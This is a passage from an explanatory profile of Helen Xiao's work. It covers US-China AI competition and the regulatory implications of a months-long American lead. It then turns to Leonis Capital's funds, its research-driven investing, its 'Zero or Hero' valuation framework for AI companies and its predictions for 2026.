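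Gregory and Hammond concede that the press overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, but they mainly criticize Americans for judging the race by American standards, such as benchmark scores and data center spending. They argue that China puts more weight on getting AI into factories and public services. The Chinese government aims for AI to reach 90 percent of six key areas by 2030. Campbell (2026) makes a similar case in the *Time* article *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*.

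This is a fair criticism of the essay, which compared language models and barely covered how widely each country used them. But setting a target does not show that a country has met it. Recorded Future also thought that adoption would decide who gained most from AI, and could not tell which country was ahead. China led in patents on uses of generative AI, but a company can patent something that few people ever use.

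Xiao helped write an essay that underestimated how fast China would catch up, but she and Ding had also spent months documenting Chinese models that few people in the West had studied. In her 2025 remark about Doubao, she complained that Americans were paying too little attention.

### Regulating with a lead of months

Opponents of regulation used DeepSeek to support their case. Its R1 model came out on the day that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and his adviser David Sacks said the model showed that Trump was right to do so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the use of Chinese competition as an argument against regulation from Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018 to the 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. A website funded by the venture firm Andreessen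 Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Toner, Xiao and Ding had relied so heavily on the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI that a single impressive Chinese model could weaken their case.

Their premise that AI companies, unlike social media companies, were asking for regulation also weakened. In 2025 OpenAI invoked competition with China in every proposal it submitted for the White House's AI plan, and its president, Greg Brockman, joined Andreessen Horowitz in launching a political fund that raised more than $100 million for candidates favorable to the industry.

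Regulation can still be justified if the American lead is only a matter of months, depending on what the rules do. If the lead is seven months and a new law delays every release by one month for testing, the lead falls to six months and stays there, because the delays do not accumulate. A law that slowed American research itself would reduce the lead more over time. If American progress slowed by 10 percent while China kept its pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in just under six years, and a lead of two and a half years would disappear in 25. The smaller lead therefore leaves room for tests and reporting requirements, but much less for rules that hinder research.

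That calculation assumes China would keep its pace. If Chinese labs still depend heavily on American research, slowing American labs would slow them too, as the essay argued. DeepSeek's own inventions make this less likely than it seemed in 2023.

China's experience offers some further support for Toner, Xiao and Ding's case for regulation. Chinese companies closed most of the gap under rules that the three had called heavy-handed. The rules hurt less than they had expected, which suggests that a country can regulate AI products and still move quickly, at least if it leaves research alone.

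## Leonis Capital: founding, funds and investment research, 2021 to 2026

When the *Foreign Affairs* essay came out in June 2023, Xiao had been at Leonis Capital for about six months, going by Fortune's account of when she left OpenAI. According to The Org's profile of her partner, Jay Zhao, the firm started in January 2021, when she was four months into her doctorate.

### Who founded Leonis

Public accounts disagree on whether Xiao was a founder. Leonis Capital wrote in an August 2025 announcement that Jay Zhao founded the firm and then "teamed up with" her. TEAMZ also names Zhao alone as founder and lists Xiao as one of two people who joined him in the leadership. But Fortune calls her a cofounder.

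Most likely, Zhao set up the firm in 2021 and Xiao joined him in December 2022, and "cofounder" refers to her position at the firm rather than when she arrived. Venture firms sometimes give the title to a partner who joins early. She could also have worked for Leonis part-time while at Columbia or OpenAI, but there is no mention of this in these accounts.

Zhao had by then been a venture investor for more than a decade, and his previous firm was an early backer of the payments company Marqeta. He says he decided in 2020 that most venture firms were following each other into popular deals and had lost touch with the technology. Leonis Capital's newsletter, The Thesis by Leonis, lists ten posts from October 2023 to May 2025, and Xiao co-wrote all of them.

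Leonis now presents itself as an AI specialist, but its early interests were wider. Preqin, a private-fund data company, says Leonis invests in AI and "Web3 protocols", meaning blockchain technology. The investor database Fundable lists banking and payments among Leonis's focus areas, and the firm's holdings include Method Financial and Decentro, which both sell financial software.

### Two small funds

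Leonis had invested all of its $10 million first fund by August 2025, when it announced a second fund of $25 million, according to Bloomberg Law. Briefly's *The questions Leonis Capital investors ask to see if a startup's tech*, a digest of a Business Insider interview with Xiao and Zhao, puts the second fund at $40 million. The interview mentions a Leonis report from November 2025, so the fund may have grown after the announcement. But the $25 million figure is safer, because it comes from the firm itself and Leonis had already called the fund fully subscribed.

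Either size is small for a venture firm. Managers commonly charge about 2 percent of a fund each year, which on $25 million is $500,000 for salaries, rent and all other expenses. Partners at a firm this small earn a lot only if its investments do very well.

Leonis claims in its announcement that its first fund ranks in the top 1 percent of funds that started in the same year, based on PitchBook data, and that its most successful investments have risen to between 50 and 200 times what it paid for them. It also reports that Nvidia and Google have bought some of the companies it invested in. Leonis does not name those companies, say which measure the ranking uses or disclose how much cash its limited partners have received.

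The increases of 50 to 200 times are "markups", or unrealized gains, in the estimated value of shares that Leonis has not yet sold. Suppose a fund of this size, $10 million, puts $100,000 into a start-up whose share price rises 200-fold, and all its other investments fail. The stake is now worth $20 million on paper, so the fund has still doubled. But if a buyer later pays 60 percent less for the company, the stake brings in $8 million and the fund has lost money. With a 50-fold rise, the stake would be worth only $5 million on paper.

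The 200-fold gain probably comes from MaintainX, which sells software for managing maintenance work in factories and other sites. Everything Startups, a start-up directory, links the gain to MaintainX, and Leonis lists the company first among its successes, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. If both figures are right, MaintainX was worth at most $12.5 million when Leonis invested, and less if it has issued new shares since. MaintainX started in 2018, so Leonis likely invested at that price in one of the company's first funding rounds, probably well before Xiao left OpenAI. The firm's best-known success may therefore reflect Zhao's judgment of business software more than Xiao's knowledge of AI.

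### Research as a way of investing

Leonis describes its method as closer to academic research than to ordinary deal-making. In 2025 it had eight research fellows, including PhDs and researchers from Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard. Its software tracks code on GitHub, academic papers and conference talks to find talented people before they start companies. Xiao said Leonis was also building Alfa, an AI system trained on the firm's past thinking and results.

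This approach suits a firm that invests very early, when a start-up may have no revenue to analyze. Leonis Capital says on its website that it is usually a company's first institutional investor. Fundable lists eight investments by the firm but none in which it led the round, meaning that it set the terms. Both can be true, because a small fund can invest first and let a larger one negotiate the terms, and Fundable's list is incomplete.

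Xiao and Zhao gave Business Insider five questions they ask founders. One is whether the founder thinks in "capability thresholds", points at which a better model makes a product possible or pointless. A company that sells summaries of medical records, for instance, should know what it would do if the next general chatbot wrote equally good summaries for free. In Briefly's excerpt, Xiao says the strongest founders build just ahead of the next technical advance.

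It is hard to tell whether any of this improves the firm's choices. Most of the praise in its announcement comes from its own limited partners and a founder it backed. A fair test would compare the people its software flagged with similar people it missed, but Leonis has published no such comparison. The firm has explained in some detail how it judges what AI companies are worth.

### Why OpenAI was not worth $300 billion

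In March 2025, SoftBank was preparing to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. Xiao and Zhao argued that this was far too high in the first part of Leonis' *Zero or Hero*. Investors often value a subscription software company by multiplying its annual recurring revenue, the yearly income from its subscriptions, by a number that reflects its growth and profits. Xiao and Zhao thought that this ignored the danger that a better or cheaper model could wipe out an AI company within months. They added a term for it:

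Value = annual recurring revenue × multiple × (1 − D)

D, the displacement factor, runs from 0 for a safe company to 1 for one whose product has become a commodity. For a developer of foundation models, the danger is that a free, open model becomes as good as the one it sells. Xiao and Zhao call this point the "zero-value threshold", because customers can switch models easily and will not pay for something they can get free. They estimated that open models caught up with closed ones after five to 22 months, and that the delay was shrinking.

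They gave OpenAI a D of 0.1 in their optimistic case and 0.2 in their pessimistic one. With expected 2025 revenue of $11.6 billion, the optimistic case was 11.6 × 20 × 0.9, or $208.8 billion, and the pessimistic one was 11.6 × 15 × 0.8, or $139.2 billion. (The essay misprints the revenue in the pessimistic case as $3.7 billion, but the result is correct for $11.6 billion.) They also judged other developers to be overpriced, especially the smaller ones, which they considered much more so.

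| Company | Estimate in "Zero or Hero" | Valuation in March 2025 | Later valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $139 billion to $209 billion | $300 billion | $852 billion (mid-2026) |
| Anthropic | $33 billion | $61.5 billion | $965 billion (mid-2026) |
| Mistral | $773 million | $6.4 billion | About $14 billion (September 2025) |
| Cohere | $128 million | $5.5 billion | About $7 billion (September 2025) |

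The mid-2026 figures come from IB Interview Questions' *How to Value AI Companies in 2026* (2026), a guide for banking job applicants. In early November, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a still higher valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That is more than four times the valuation that Xiao and Zhao thought too high, and six times their optimistic estimate.

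In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). On December 1 it was still trying to complete a round of up to $20 billion. The gains of investors who bought at a $300 billion valuation are mostly unrealized, as are those of Leonis's own fund. Investors could still come to share Xiao and Zhao's view, but the market would have to fall a very long way.

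### What went wrong with the estimate

The displacement factor (D), the essay's new idea, had little effect on its verdict on OpenAI. With D at zero, the optimistic case comes to $232 billion, still well short of $300 billion. OpenAI looked overpriced because the essay set the highest revenue multiple at 20. SoftBank's price was about 26 times expected 2025 revenue, but it would be only 13 times 2026 revenue if revenue doubled that year. A formula that uses one year's revenue can badly undervalue a company growing that fast.

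Xiao and Zhao's larger claim was that a developer less than six months ahead of open models would probably enter a "death zone". The lead in 2026 has averaged only about four months, yet investors have valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to a trillion dollars or more each. A short lead seems to be worth much more than Xiao and Zhao expected, perhaps because many customers will pay for the best model available even if a free one will match it within months.

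Their own evidence also weakened their argument. They took OpenAI's loss of 16 points of market share from 2023 to 2024 as proof that customers switch easily. But Anthropic, which also sells closed models, gained 12 points in the same period. Easy switching is dangerous for any one developer, but it does not mean that customers move to open models.

Xiao and Zhao's argument about costs was better supported. They warned that developers must spend enormous sums training a model before it earns anything, and that revenue growth can hide this. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI probably earns a decent margin on running its models, but that marketing and staff costs bring its operating margin close to zero, before counting research and development. High valuations therefore still depend on future profits.

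### Why specialized applications might last longer

The second part of Leonis' *Zero or Hero*, from April 2025, covers companies that build products on top of other firms' models. Xiao and Zhao wrote it with Liang Wu, a researcher at Harvard Business School. These companies face a different threat than model developers do, because the next foundation model may do the same job as their product as a standard feature. Xiao, Zhao and Wu sorted applications by how specialized they are and how hard they are to build.

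| Type of product | Examples in the essay | Risk that foundation models absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| General, simple | Text generation, summaries, generic chatbots | High |
| Specialized, simple | Chatbots and data extraction for one industry | Medium to high |
| General, complex | Cursor for programming, Perplexity for search | Medium |
| Specialized, complex | Harvey for law, Hippocratic AI for health care | Lower |

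The argument for specialization is that model developers add the features that the most people will use, so they are more likely to build a tool for everyone's emails than one for psychiatric notes. A specialized company can also collect data that nobody else has, build its product into its customers' daily work and meet regulations that a general chatbot does not. Xiao and her coauthors think most AI products quickly meet 80 percent of customers' needs, but that the last 20 percent takes five to ten times longer. That last part makes customers trust the product and is hard to copy.

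Their cautionary example is software that finds and emails potential customers for sales teams. One such company, 11x, reached a valuation of about $350 million in 2024, but 70 to 80 percent of the businesses that tried its product reportedly left within three months. They gave such companies a D of 0.7 to 0.9, which would remove most of the companies' value.

The essay's subtitle predicts that specialized applications will survive, but its ranking puts a simple product for one industry at greater risk than a complex one for everybody. The essay concedes that most specialized AI applications are simple. It also reports that several lawyers with access to Harvey still preferred ChatGPT or Perplexity. Complexity seems to protect a company more than specialization does, but that protection does not last when models keep improving.

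They then argue that, before the discount for displacement, AI applications deserve higher multiples than ordinary software, partly because their profit margins are better. That is doubtful, since an application usually has to pay a model developer for every answer it gives. By January 2026, they were warning that companies paid by results would face pressure on their margins because their costs rise with usage. That month Xiao told Fortune that AI companies should be valued close to ordinary software companies or even below them. Her two positions are consistent if displacement is likely enough: at a D of 0.5, an AI company needs twice the usual multiple to match the value of an ordinary software company with the same revenue.

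Xiao has a financial interest in these arguments. Leonis invests heavily in applications, and the essay uses three of its companies as favorable examples: Describe AI and Sully AI in health care, and Amy.vc, which automates the work of junior analysts. The first part also mentions Unify.ai, another Leonis company, which helps developers switch between models. The essays identify all four as Leonis investments. A $25 million fund is also too small to buy a meaningful share of OpenAI, so Leonis would benefit if investors moved their money from model developers to applications. Even the pessimistic parts suit a firm that buys early, because lower valuations let it buy more of each company. This interest is a reason to give more weight to claims that later events can test, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

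### The lag and the predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Xiao said that investors trail AI research by three to five years. In Leonis' *Our Predictions for 2026* (2026), she, Wu and Zhao separately estimated that the stories people tell about AI trail changes in it by 12 to 24 months. Xiao's longer figure fits some cases well, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, three years before most investors rushed into language models. It does not fit cases such as DeepSeek's R1, since Nvidia's shares crashed a week after its release. Investors may react faster to a famous change than to a gradual one. Leonis also benefits from the claim that investors lag behind research, because it markets itself on reading research early.

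The January essay is more candid about its authors' mistakes than most investor writing. They admitted that they had been too optimistic about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They wrote that agents had mostly disappointed in 2025 because companies lacked software to help the agents keep track of long tasks and recover from errors. They also conceded that closed models were still pulling ahead on the hardest work, which significantly qualifies "Zero or Hero".

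They then made three predictions for the end of 2026:

- Three or more groups that rely on other developers' models will have reached first place in major benchmark rankings.
- At least one leading developer will have kept an advanced capability in its own products for six months or more before selling other companies access to it.
- At least one AI start-up with $50 million or more in annual recurring revenue will have confirmed that most of it comes from charging for results.

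These predictions are much easier to check than a claim that OpenAI is overvalued. The first already had an example: in December 2025 Poetiq, with fewer than ten people, led the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test by organizing the work of other companies' models. But a "major" ranking is undefined, which leaves room for argument. The third could fail even if the trend it describes is real, because start-ups rarely publish a breakdown of their revenue. Intercom, for example, charges 99 cents for each customer query its AI resolves, down from $1.90 after customers objected, but still earned most of its money from ordinary subscriptions.

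The second prediction reflected a warning that selling access to models is a fragile business. Anthropic does not fit that view easily. In "Zero or Hero", Xiao and Zhao estimated that Anthropic earned 85 percent of its revenue from selling access, compared with 27 percent for OpenAI, but by mid-2026 Anthropic had the higher valuation. Its own products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, may have changed its share of revenue from access by then.

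### Her present role

Xiao remains a partner at Leonis, according to Informa. Her biography there says she was named to the Forbes 30 Under 30 list and that her work at the firm is the subject of an extensive Harvard Business School case study. The Org's profile of Zhao also mentions a Harvard case, on how Leonis invests in AI. The firm published the report "From Stopwatches to Systems of Action" in April 2026 and does not appear to have announced a third fund since.

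Xiao's next listed appearance is at the SuperReturn Venture conference in Berlin in June 2027, in a session called "Alpha or beta? Rethinking venture strategy in the age of AI". Beta is the return an investor gets from a rising market, and alpha is what the investor's own judgment adds.
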